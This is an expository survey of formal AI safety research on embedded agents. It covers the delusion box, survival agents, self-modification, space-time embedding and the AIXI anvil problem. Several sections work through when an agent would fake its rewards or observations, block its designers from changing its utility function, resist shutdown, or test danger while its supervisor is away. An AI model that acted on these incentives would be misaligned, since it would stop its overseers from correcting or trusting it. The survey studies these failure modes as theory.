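*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* first gives the agent control over its own inputs through a "delusion box" placed between the agent and the environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action and a small program, which the box runs on the environment's output before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any shortcut a real machine might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

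If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that seeks reward can program the box to return 1 at every step. But it may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be its average reward if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, because rewards are never below 0 even if there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because rewards are never above 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

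P > P × r̄ + 1 − P, which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With an ordinary reward of 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and with 0.9 it is about 0.91. These figures are upper limits, since the argument assumes the worst about using the box and the best about leaving it alone. If the agent would still earn r̄ after trying to use a box that didn't exist, any P above zero would be enough. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident.

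The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid with one tile that lets an agent that steps on it replace all its later rewards with the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶. The demonstration makes the incentive easy to see, but it can't show how readily a machine would find such a shortcut by itself, because the programmers put the tile there.

### Four agents

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

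| Agent | Utility | Use of the box | If its code can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | Sets the reward to 1 | Acts only to survive, in a special case |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, at most once | Fakes the observations | Depends on the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each input it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Similar to a survival agent, but blind while it uses the box |
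| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more environments its history has ruled out | Does not use it consistently | Protects its code in order to keep learning |

The goal-seeking agent halves the weight of success with each step of delay, so it may use the box even when P is small, if cheating is faster. If it could fake the right observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to reach the goal without the box, it cheats once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. The reward-seeking agent can alter its reward and still see the world, because the reward is a separate part of the percept. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose their view of the world.

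The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it wrote the program that the box runs, so the output teaches it nothing new. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. The agent also assigns no value to jumping into a trap where every observation would be the same whatever it did, even though it could then predict its future perfectly.

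Orseau said in the interview that this version works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and, for example, watch television static forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a later version that maximises the expected change in the agent's beliefs. Random noise does not change those beliefs once the agent knows that it is noise. The paper also reports that missing probability can stop some knowledge-seeking agents from seeking knowledge.

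Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that such an agent's utility function is too specialised for many of the jobs people want done. He proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one example, the agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches a variable in the environment. It can average 0.875 by watching the variable, but only 0.5 if it keeps running the delusion box, which alters its observations so that it can no longer see the variable. The agent therefore chooses not to use the box. Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof, and notes that in a deterministic environment the agent no longer needs to watch once its model is accurate.

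### Letting the environment write the code

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and change it. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. An infinitely fast device outside the environment still executes that code. Ring and Orseau did not move this computation into the environment until a 2012 paper, *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*.

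To evaluate a possible future, the agent assumes that whatever code the environment returns will choose the later actions, and it scores the results with its original utility function. Death therefore has no fixed reward in this model. Suppose a reward-seeking agent looks 100 steps ahead and expects a reward of 0.5 per step with its current code. If the replacement code would collect 0.4 per step, being overwritten lowers the agent's expected total reward by 10. If the replacement would collect nothing, the loss is 50.

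Ring and Orseau define a survival agent to isolate the motive of self-preservation. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. Even a code repair that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged counts as death, but if someone deletes the agent and later restores it from a backup, its utility returns to 1.

A survival agent may stop exploring even though it benefits from learning about threats. In Ring and Orseau's example, action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and thinks action 0 is otherwise harmless. Trying action 0 would lose it 0.1 intact steps on average, so it will try the action only if it expects the information to gain it more than 0.1 intact steps in the future. Once it stops trying action 0, it gets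 no further evidence about it and would not find out if the action became safe. Here the agent risks losing only one step, but the same trade-off appears in theorems about exploration that permanently destroys the agent.

### When seeking reward becomes seeking survival

Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like an optimal survival agent. They make the argument for a special case with these assumptions:

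- Only two programs can ever run: the original code and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to return a reward of 0.
- While the original code runs, the box can supply the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The altered reward does not hide anything, so the agent still receives full information about the environment.
- The agent already knows its environment, and looks as far ahead as the survival agent does.

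If the original code is running, an optimal agent has set the box to 1, so its reward is 1. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Two optimal agents with the same utility function and horizon assign the same value to any given course of action.

The box changes how much risk the agent will accept. Without it, a reward-seeking agent that earns 0.5 per step over 100 steps would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming the simpleton for any bonus above about 0.05. With the box, the agent already gets the maximum reward, so it can't gain a bonus and has no reason to accept any avoidable risk to its code.

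The equivalence between the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent holds only if the replacement code gets little reward, as the simpleton does with its reward of 0. If engineers instead installed a program that left the box set to 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing and have no reason to stop them, but the survival agent would still count the change as death.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard likewise describes their case for the delusion box as incomplete proofs in formal notation. Ring and Orseau think the special case has a more general meaning, and that an agent that has to learn about its environment should end up behaving in the same way. They don't prove this about learning agents, and such an agent could stop exploring before it discovered the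 box.

The other agents have a harder choice because they can't see the real environment while using the box. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box undisturbed, which could involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The box becomes more attractive if pursuing the goal without it is dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to avoid being overwritten, but each look brings inputs that it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it would learn nothing as a simpleton. But it isn't satisfied by staying intact, so it can't retreat to a safe place and stay there.

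### Changes an agent makes to itself

All of these agents judge new code by their original utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when a designer chooses another rule. In the paper's model, every action also selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. In its example, a chess program earns reward for winning, but a bug in its text interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

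Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program expects an average utility of 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly. If winning were no longer its goal, its play would earn only 0.1 per step by the original measure. This change of goal takes effect after the current move.

| Type of agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
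| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | The present one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have at the time | 5 | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that setting its utility to 1 is always optimal for the hedonistic agent, so it submits the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent between the two options, so it may damage itself by accident. The researchers think this typically happens to agents designed on the assumption that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself. Only the realistic agent sees that its future self would play worse, so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

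In their proof for realistic agents, they suppose that the present policy is optimal by the original utility function but selects a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. Because the model gives every percept a positive probability, selecting that successor has a strictly lower value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal policy would not select it. The successor must therefore act optimally too, and so must its own successor. The agent may still make harmless changes, for example to run faster. Hibbard had earlier proved only that one optimal policy never modifies itself, on the assumption that the environment can't read or write the agent's program.

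Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. By "harmless" they mean that the agent performs no worse by its original utility function, and they call it nearly tautological that such "realistic" agents do well by that measure. Their theorem assumes that percepts can't depend on the agent's modifications to itself, which excludes an environment that reads the agent's code and responds to it. The theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from using a delusion box. If the original utility function is the latest reward, a realistic agent can tamper with the reward while leaving that function unchanged.

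The guarantee also needs perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. With utilities between 0 and 1, its worst-case loss after t steps of possible self-modification is, up to a constant factor,

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss can reach 10 by step 67, which is everything the agent could have gained. Because of discounting, ruining everything from step 67 onwards lowers the value measured from the first step by less than 0.01, so a policy that does so is within the agent's tolerance. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01, however, loses about 0.2 at worst, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and assume that people have no way to correct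 the agent along the way.

### Changes made by other people

A realistic agent has the same reason to prevent its designers from changing its utility function as it has to avoid changing it itself. Everitt and colleagues name this as the main risk of the design, since the agent would resist if its designers got the utility function wrong and tried to change it.

The chess program from the earlier example earns 0.5 per step, with γ = 0.9. Its designers plan to replace its utility function after the current step, and the new version would earn 0.2 per step as measured by the old function. Allowing the change is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. If the program can block the change permanently by spending one step earning nothing, blocking is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it blocks the change. If the new version would instead earn 0.6 per step by the old measure, the program would prefer the change. Designers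 can therefore rely on the program to accept upgrades that serve the old utility function better, but they most need to make a change when that function is wrong.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, observes that shutting an agent down can be seen as changing its goal, and changing its goal can be seen as shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. In both cases, the agent's loss is the difference between what it would have achieved and what happens without it, measured by its present goal.

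This resistance has less formal support than the results on self-modification. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Everitt and colleagues, along with later work on reward tampering, for a "formally derived" incentive to modify the human process that enforces an agent's goal. But Everitt and colleagues' 2016 theorems cover only changes the agent makes to itself, and a footnote excludes changes made by anyone else. The incentive does follow from the same comparison of values if a model lets the agent influence its designers, and its strength depends on how much value the agent would lose by blocking their changes.

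The ignorant agent has no such incentive, because it doesn't foresee that a change would affect its later actions. The hedonistic agent welcomes a utility function that is easier to satisfy, but once it has set its utility to 1, it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function, which would cut its value from 10 to 5. Everitt and colleagues warn that it could then become a survival agent that is hard to stop. They also mention a milder outcome, in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. That would happen if it judged the future by its new function alone, because that function gives 1 to every history, including those in which the designers intervene.

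## Agents computed by their environment

In Ring and Orseau's 2011 model, the environment stores the agent's code, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. No real machine has such a device. A robot's processor takes time to compute a decision, gives off heat and breaks when the robot does. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring move the rest of the agent into the environment in two steps. Space embedding puts the agent's memory there along with its code, and space-time embedding makes the environment run the code as well. Their companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, moves only the memory.

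| Model | Code | Memory | What runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Outside the environment | Outside | An unlimited outside device |
| Ring and Orseau's 2011 model | Inside | Outside | An unlimited outside device |
| *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* | Outside | Inside | An unlimited outside device |
| Space embedding | Inside | Inside | An unlimited outside device |
| Space-time embedding | Inside | Inside | The environment |

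### Space embedding

As in the 2011 model, the agent proposes its next policy and the environment returns the one it will actually have, but "policy" now covers memory as well as code. The environment can write anything into the agent's memory and code, so the model needs no separate channel for percepts. A camera image, for example, is a change to some of the agent's bits. The agent can also predict changes to itself, such as its owners installing new sensors or more efficient code.

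An environment with access to an agent's code can give different rewards to two agents that always act alike. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-seeking agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent π, there is an environment that gives π a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. In this environment, π would get no reward even if it learned everything about its situation, while a copy of π with one redundant instruction added would get 1 at every step. A dualistic environment would have to give both the same rewards, because it receives only their actions, which are identical.

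This result rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but a designer can still rank agents by their average performance. If the environment that punishes π has probability 0.001, and values lie between 0 and 1, it lowers π's average value by at most 0.001.

### Space-time embedding

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example in which the reward depends on how an agent arrives at its action as well as on the action itself. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. If a device outside the environment did the calculation, it would produce no heat in the environment and the agent could safely take all ten prizes. If the environment runs the agent, the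 calculation itself has physical effects, such as heat, which a model with an outside device leaves out.

Space-time embedding needs no separate limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. The agent may also be able to improve the hardware it runs on, or damage it. Orseau and Ring define the value of such an agent as

V(π_1:t−1) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1:t−1) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)],

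where the sum runs over every possible π_t. The terms are:

- π_t is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t, including its code and memory, and π_1:t is the sequence of these contents from step 1 to step t.
- ρ(π_t | π_1:t−1) is the probability that the environment produces π_t after the earlier sequence. It represents the laws of the world, or the designer's best estimate of them.
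- u(π_1:t) is the utility of the sequence so far, between 0 and 1.
- γ_t is the weight of step t. The weights of all steps add up to 1.
- V(π_1:t) is the value of everything that comes after step t.

AIXI's value equation includes a choice of the best action at every step, but this one does not, because ρ covers everything that happens after the start, including what the agent does. Only the initial program π_1 is left to choose, and the optimal agent is the program of at most l bits with the highest V(π_1). Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define this program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the environment's initial conditions ultimately produce the agent.

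The limit l is the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best program for an unknown environment might be infinitely long. Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary. The limit applies only to the initial program, and the agent can later grow to whatever size the environment allows.

### The heart and the gliders

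Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The initial program is a square block of cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. Part of the block is a pattern they call the agent's heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the block and destroy the heart.

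Suppose the steps after the first have weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and a glider destroys an unprotected heart with probability 0.1 at each step. The heart's value is then 0.09/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A larger pattern that deflects most gliders and reduces the risk to 0.01 has a value of about 0.91. The programmers should choose it if it fits within l cells. With enough cells, the best pattern might detect gliders and respond to them intelligently.

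The same calculation gives very different results for other utility functions. The table also includes a pattern that destroys its own heart at the first opportunity.

| Utility is 1 | Unprotected heart | Protected heart | Destroys its own heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the heart is intact | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Once the heart is gone | 0.53 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model has no death state and no separate death reward. After a glider destroys the heart, the environment continues and the agent's cells still contain some pattern, so the sum continues too. The loss of the heart matters only because u changes. Orseau and Ring also mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid. A pattern that breaks up into debris with 200 live cells would then be better than one that stays intact with 100. (If ρ is a semimeasure, as they suggest it could be, missing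 probability again counts as zero, here the lowest possible utility.)

Shutdown works in the same way. Suppose an operator can erase the agent, and the designers set utility to 1 after an authorised erasure so that the agent won't resist. A protected heart is worth 0.91 because a glider might still destroy it, while an agent that the operator erases at the first step is worth 1. The best initial program would therefore try to get itself erased. To remove this incentive, the designers would have to make erasure worth exactly as much as continuing.

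The definition of V includes a utility function, but the program with the highest value need not contain that function. A heart behind a passive wall, for example, can have a high value even though nothing in the pattern represents survival. In this model, "self-preservation" describes what the designer selects for, and the selected agent may or may not reason about its own survival.

### Where the agent ends

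The programmers specify exactly which cells make up the agent at the first step. After that, the agent's cells and their neighbours affect each other, so the boundary between them may quickly blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest viewing the later π_t as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function needs, up to the whole environment.

The choice of window affects what counts as survival. If the window stays fixed on the original cells, an agent that moves its heart aside to avoid a glider gets the same score as if it had lost the heart. If the window covers the whole grid, the heart counts wherever it goes, and a copy that arose independently may also count. Orseau and Ring say that what it means for an agent to live or die depends on what identifies the agent, and they leave the question open.

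The boundary between agent and environment is also unclear for ordinary learning agents that use their surroundings as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which the environment served as external memory for reinforcement learning agents. It also proves that some environments reduce the number of observations an agent needs to represent its history. Such an agent could lose part of its memory without damage to its own hardware.

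### When the environment can alter memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a deterministic agent has one way to check a record that the environment may have rewritten. It can work out what it would have done at each step, and if a recorded action differs, the record is false.

Orseau and Ring prove that this check can miss any number of changes. Suppose the environment lets the agent act for ten steps, then deletes the last five from its memory and changes the last remaining observation. The recorded actions are still the ones the agent would have taken, because none of them came after the altered observation. If this keeps happening, then after 1,000 steps the agent has a consistent record of about 500 steps and no sign of the 100 alterations. The process also reveals to the environment, without the agent's knowledge, how the agent reacts to different observations from the same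 starting point.

An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing steps. However, an environment that can predict the agent's actions can replace the whole record with a false one of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that agents seeking reward or accurate predictions eventually become predictable in some environments, which can then deceive them without limit.

Orseau and Ring think the knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive. If its actions were always predictable, it could never tell apart two environments that differ only in how they respond to actions it doesn't take, but an earlier theorem shows that it eventually does. They conclude that an environment can deceive this agent only finitely many times, although they admit that they haven't ruled out a systematic way of turning a true record into a false one. They present these claims about particular agents as arguments,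 not proofs.

They do prove that choosing at random can help. In their example, the environment gives the agent the same memory after each of its first two actions, with no reward. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from its second action. If the action is the same, it gives no reward and returns the same memory again. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses uniformly among n actions gets a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/n, which is ½ for two actions and 0.9 for ten. (The paper gives the average as 1/n, which is right only for two actions.)

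Hibbard compares this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A player whose opponent can predict its choices always loses, but one that chooses at random wins half the time. In Hibbard's simulations of repeated games, winning increased a player's computing resources and losing reduced them. Unless both players made random choices often enough, one eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered.

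Hibbard also suggests a partial defence against false memories. An agent with a small memory that the environment can neither read nor change can store keys there and use them to check the rest of its records. The agent would have a reason to protect this memory whatever its goals. The defence requires part of the agent to be outside the environment's reach, and a fully embedded agent has no such part.

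An agent that knows its memory may be false doesn't know how many steps it has lived through, so it can't estimate its chance of death by counting them, as AIXI does. Orseau and Ring propose that the agent should consider every environment and every time at which its present memory could have arisen. Because its record of its actions may also be false, they give equal weight to all action sequences of the same length. They suspect that there is no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

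### Whether the framework predicts anything

Wyeth and Hutter accept that space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but write that it makes "so few assumptions that we are not convinced" it is a useful theory of intelligence. A simple construction supports their doubt. Take any program of at most l bits, and let the utility u be 1 if the sequence began with that program and 0 otherwise. That program is then optimal, whether it protects itself, destroys itself or does nothing. The framework therefore implies nothing about self-preservation until someone specifies u.

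The equation also needs the distribution ρ. Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to calculate ρ, and so can't be the basis for solving the problems of embedded agents. Soares adds that a designer who supplies ρ has already described what we believe about the world, so the equation explains little about how an agent inside the world could learn about it. Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", but hope the framework will help identify what we would need to know to solve the equation.

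Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, takes ρ to be a universal prior that favours simple programs, updated on the agent's present state of mind. The utility of another state of mind b then counts towards the value of the present state a with a weight of roughly 2^−K(b|a), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a. Nobody can compute these weights, but each extra 10 bits of program length reduces the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The weight doesn't depend on whether b will occur in the same body, so an agent would lose little by being destroyed if a close copy survived. The meaning of death therefore depends heavily on the choice of ρ.

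*Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Demski and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the equation defines intelligence from the point of view of a designer who thinks about the world from outside and selects an agent to put in it. An embedded agent can't take this point of view because it has to reason from inside the world.

Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* uses a similar model for an agent that selects its own next version. The agent treats its future versions as part of the environment, so it has to establish that they will behave well. The model includes a probability that the boundary between agent and environment will break down at the next step, and a separate utility for that event. If the probability is 0.1, the utility of a breakdown is 0 and the utility is otherwise 0.8, the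 expected utility is 0.72. If a breakdown had a utility of 0.9, the expected utility would be 0.81 and the agent would prefer a breakdown. This utility acts as a death reward, and the modeller again has to choose it.

In this model, the agent adopts a new version only if it can prove that doing so is at least as good as a default action. Fallenstein and Soares show that the agent may trust its next version's proofs too much or too little. Suppose it wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. If it trusts every proof its next version could find, it can reason that the next version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. Every version reasons this way, so nobody presses the button. If the agent doesn't trust such proofs, it can't approve even an obviously safe change to its code. One partial remedy gives each version a weaker logical system than the last,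 but an agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven changes.

### A computational account from 2025

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes more specific assumptions about the environment, namely that it can simulate any algorithm and that every part of it follows the same local rule. The Game of Life meets both conditions. An agent is then a finite automaton that the environment simulates, using some cells for its inputs, some for its outputs and some for its internal state.

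In the Game of Life, the next state of a 10-by-10 block depends on the block itself and the 44 cells around it. Its state five steps later depends on the block and the 300 cells around it, because influences can travel one cell per step. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an automaton's input cells are exactly the cells that determine its internal state a fixed number of steps ahead, the usual model of an agent and a separate environment is correct. In that model, an agent with memory interacts with a partially observable Markov decision process. A 10-by-10 internal state that updates every five steps would therefore need all 300 surrounding cells as inputs. If a glider can reach the internal state through cells that aren't inputs, the theorem doesn't apply.

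Even if the condition holds, these definitions don't identify death. A glider that enters through the input cells and wrecks the automaton is formally just an input followed by a new internal state. As in Orseau and Ring's framework, something else has to determine which states count as a loss.

The model limits what an embedded agent can do. An automaton with 20 internal cells, each alive or dead, has about a million possible states, so if its inputs stay the same, it has to repeat itself within about a million updates. The environment may also need several steps to compute one update of the automaton, so a glider could arrive before the automaton reacts. AIXI can't exist inside such an environment because it needs unlimited computation.

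Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past inputs and outputs. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity, and that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal.

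Interactivity is meant to measure continual learning, but it also assigns a value to some of the ways an agent can end. If an automaton freezes and its inputs and outputs stop changing, its interactivity is close to zero, about the lowest possible value. An agent that maximised interactivity would therefore have a reason to avoid that state, much as one that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid death. The experiments don't test this, because the simulated agents observed only their own previous actions, so nothing in their surroundings could destroy them.

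## Whether AIXI can represent its own destruction

Space-time embedding puts the whole agent inside the environment but does not explain how such an agent would learn. Other theorists have kept AIXI and asked whether it could recognise that a physical machine produces its choices. AIXI evaluates an action by assuming that it will keep choosing the best action at every later step, whatever happens in the environment. In the theorists' usual test case, a machine built to approximate AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what would happen, without foreseeing that its choices would stop.

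Theorists call this the anvil problem. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau thought that even a dualistic agent could predict that an anvil would kill it. Bensinger (2014) argues the opposite in *The Problem with AIXI*, through a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and Rob, who presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own.

Xia first suggests attaching a scanner that reports the state of the machine's transistors, so that AIXI can learn how its hardware works. Rob replies that AIXI could predict every scanner reading and still calculate its future actions as if its memory would always be intact. The readings are only more percepts, and the formula for choosing actions stays the same.

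### Training AIXI to avoid danger

Xia then proposes a supervisor who lowers the reward whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil or approaches a volcano. AIXI would not need to understand death if it expected low rewards near anything deadly. Rob answers that this works badly where a single wrong movement is fatal, as for a robot that rescues climbers and has to work at the edge of cliffs. Rob also makes three more general objections:

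- AIXI would learn what its programmers consider dangerous. It would expect no punishment for a threat that they are likely to overlook.
- Small punishments at the top of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. To deter AIXI, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still collect. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is up to 10, but a supervisor can take away at most 1 per step.
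- AIXI would notice that punishments come from the supervisor's button, and would have a reason to test the cliff when the supervisor was away.

Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it would expect to return there if its body were destroyed. Rob objects that this false belief might make AIXI afraid of other things too, or that AIXI might find evidence against it.

Rob Bensinger's case relies partly on the observation that people don't drop anvils on their own heads. A commenter called Cyan replied that only constant supervision had kept Cyan's children from being maimed or killed by that kind of mistake. Bensinger agreed that any agent needs good data, but said the important question was whether AIXI would ever stop making such mistakes.

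### Halting programs and endless zeros

Xia next tries changing AIXI's hypotheses instead of its rewards. The programs that generate percepts could print a third symbol, 2, as well as 0 and 1. If the designer deletes every program that prints anything else after a 2, then 2 behaves like death. Allowing programs to halt would have the same effect more naturally.

Rob's objection is that AIXI would give such programs too little weight. For any program that reproduces AIXI's past and then halts, a shorter one reproduces the same past and continues. If the rule "stop when the anvil lands" takes 20 extra bits, the halting program starts with about a millionth of its rival's weight. Both programs predict the same percepts until the anvil lands, so nothing AIXI observes before then can change that ratio. If ordinary life is worth 10, AIXI would drop the anvil for any bonus above about 0.00001.

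Xia replies that AIXI doesn't need a special symbol for death, because it could learn to expect endless blank input. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should give a high probability to 2 followed by zeros forever. Some deaths might look to AIXI like a similar decline to endless zeros, and a future of zero reward would deter it as effectively as death would.

Rob answers that nothing in AIXI's past supports this prediction. Its experience before the cliff is a complicated mixture in which every run of 0s was eventually followed by a 1 and every punishment ended. The simplest program that fits this history is very unlikely to predict permanent 0s after the jump. Rob compares AIXI to a person who keeps getting burned and cut while trying to make toast, but who would not conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt.

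This answer is convincing for an agent whose percepts have never been interrupted, but an agent can have partial evidence of its own destruction. In the comments on Bensinger's dialogue, itaibn0 describes an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places that share data. When one is destroyed, the agent can no longer receive data or act there. If each of ten machines brings in a tenth of the reward, the agent sees its reward fall from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as it loses the first three. It then has a countdown much like Xia's, and a short program would predict zero reward once the last machine is gone.

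Cyan also disputed the claim about program length. A program that simulates physics accurately already predicts that the anvil will crush the processor. To keep producing normal percepts afterwards, it needs an exception for that one piece of matter. If the exception takes 20 bits, the odds are a million to one in favour of death. But itaibn0 pointed out that every serious hypothesis already has to single out that piece of matter to specify where AIXI's percepts come from.

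The dispute therefore depends on what a program does when the wire it reads from no longer exists. It might print a blank forever, print a description of whatever is now where the wire was, or get stuck and print nothing. The commenters did not establish which of these programs is shortest, and the answer may depend on the programming language used to measure length.

### How far missing probability helps

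Rob treats halting programs as an addition to AIXI, but Wyeth pointed out in a later comment on the dialogue that standard AIXI already considers histories that end. Under some of its hypotheses, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than one, and the missing probability corresponds to the history ending. Wyeth added that such an ending could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. AIXI can therefore represent the end of its percepts, at least in this sense.

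AIXI still has to connect the missing probability with the anvil. It can't learn of the danger from direct experience, just as it can't with Martin and colleagues' cliff, so whether it makes the connection depends on its initial weights and on indirect evidence.

Bensinger also objected that a halting program predicts the end of everything, rather than a world that continues without AIXI. The distinction doesn't matter to an agent that only counts its own rewards, since it receives none in either case, but it does matter to an agent with goals in the outside world. Another commenter, V_V, gave the example of an AI that crashes its spacecraft into an asteroid to save the Earth. If the AI's hypothesis ends with the crash, it doesn't include the Earth surviving.

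AIXI can represent incapacitation without any missing probability. V_V noted that its hypotheses include programs that ignore AIXI's actions after a certain point and let a subroutine act instead. If a damaged processor would keep sending out the actions of some computable program, a hypothesis in which that program takes over from AIXI predicts exactly the percepts that would follow the damage. AIXI would then represent the damage as disconnecting its choices from the world, and would expect the correct rewards.

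Whether AIXI can learn that an event would stop its choices from taking effect depends on which actions its history records. Suppose that engineers briefly disturb the processor, so that AIXI's formula selects action 1 but the machine performs action 0. If the history records the selected action, 1, AIXI can learn that this kind of disturbance stops its choices from taking effect. If it records the performed action, 0, the history shows only a poor action followed by a poor reward, and AIXI learns nothing about the danger. The standard theory assumes that the selected action is always performed, so it doesn't distinguish the two records.

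According to Wyeth, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. AIXI would watch its movements through a camera, much as people see their own hands writing, and build a model of its hardware from what it saw. Wyeth acknowledges that this model might leave out the part that produces and stores the actions, but the anvil would crush that part too.

### Joint AIXI

A more direct approach is to let the agent's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Hutter mentioned this possibility in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Wyeth and Hutter analysed it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its mixture ξ_U covers whole sequences of alternating actions and percepts. After a history h and an action a, it gives the next percept e the probability

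ξ_U(e | h, a) = ξ_U(h, a, e) / ξ_U(h, a).

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, it pulls a lever with probability 0.9 and the lever gives a reward of 1. In the second, it pulls the lever with probability 0.1 and the lever gives no reward. Ordinary AIXI values pulling the lever at 0.5. Joint AIXI values it at 0.9, because pulling the lever raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it.

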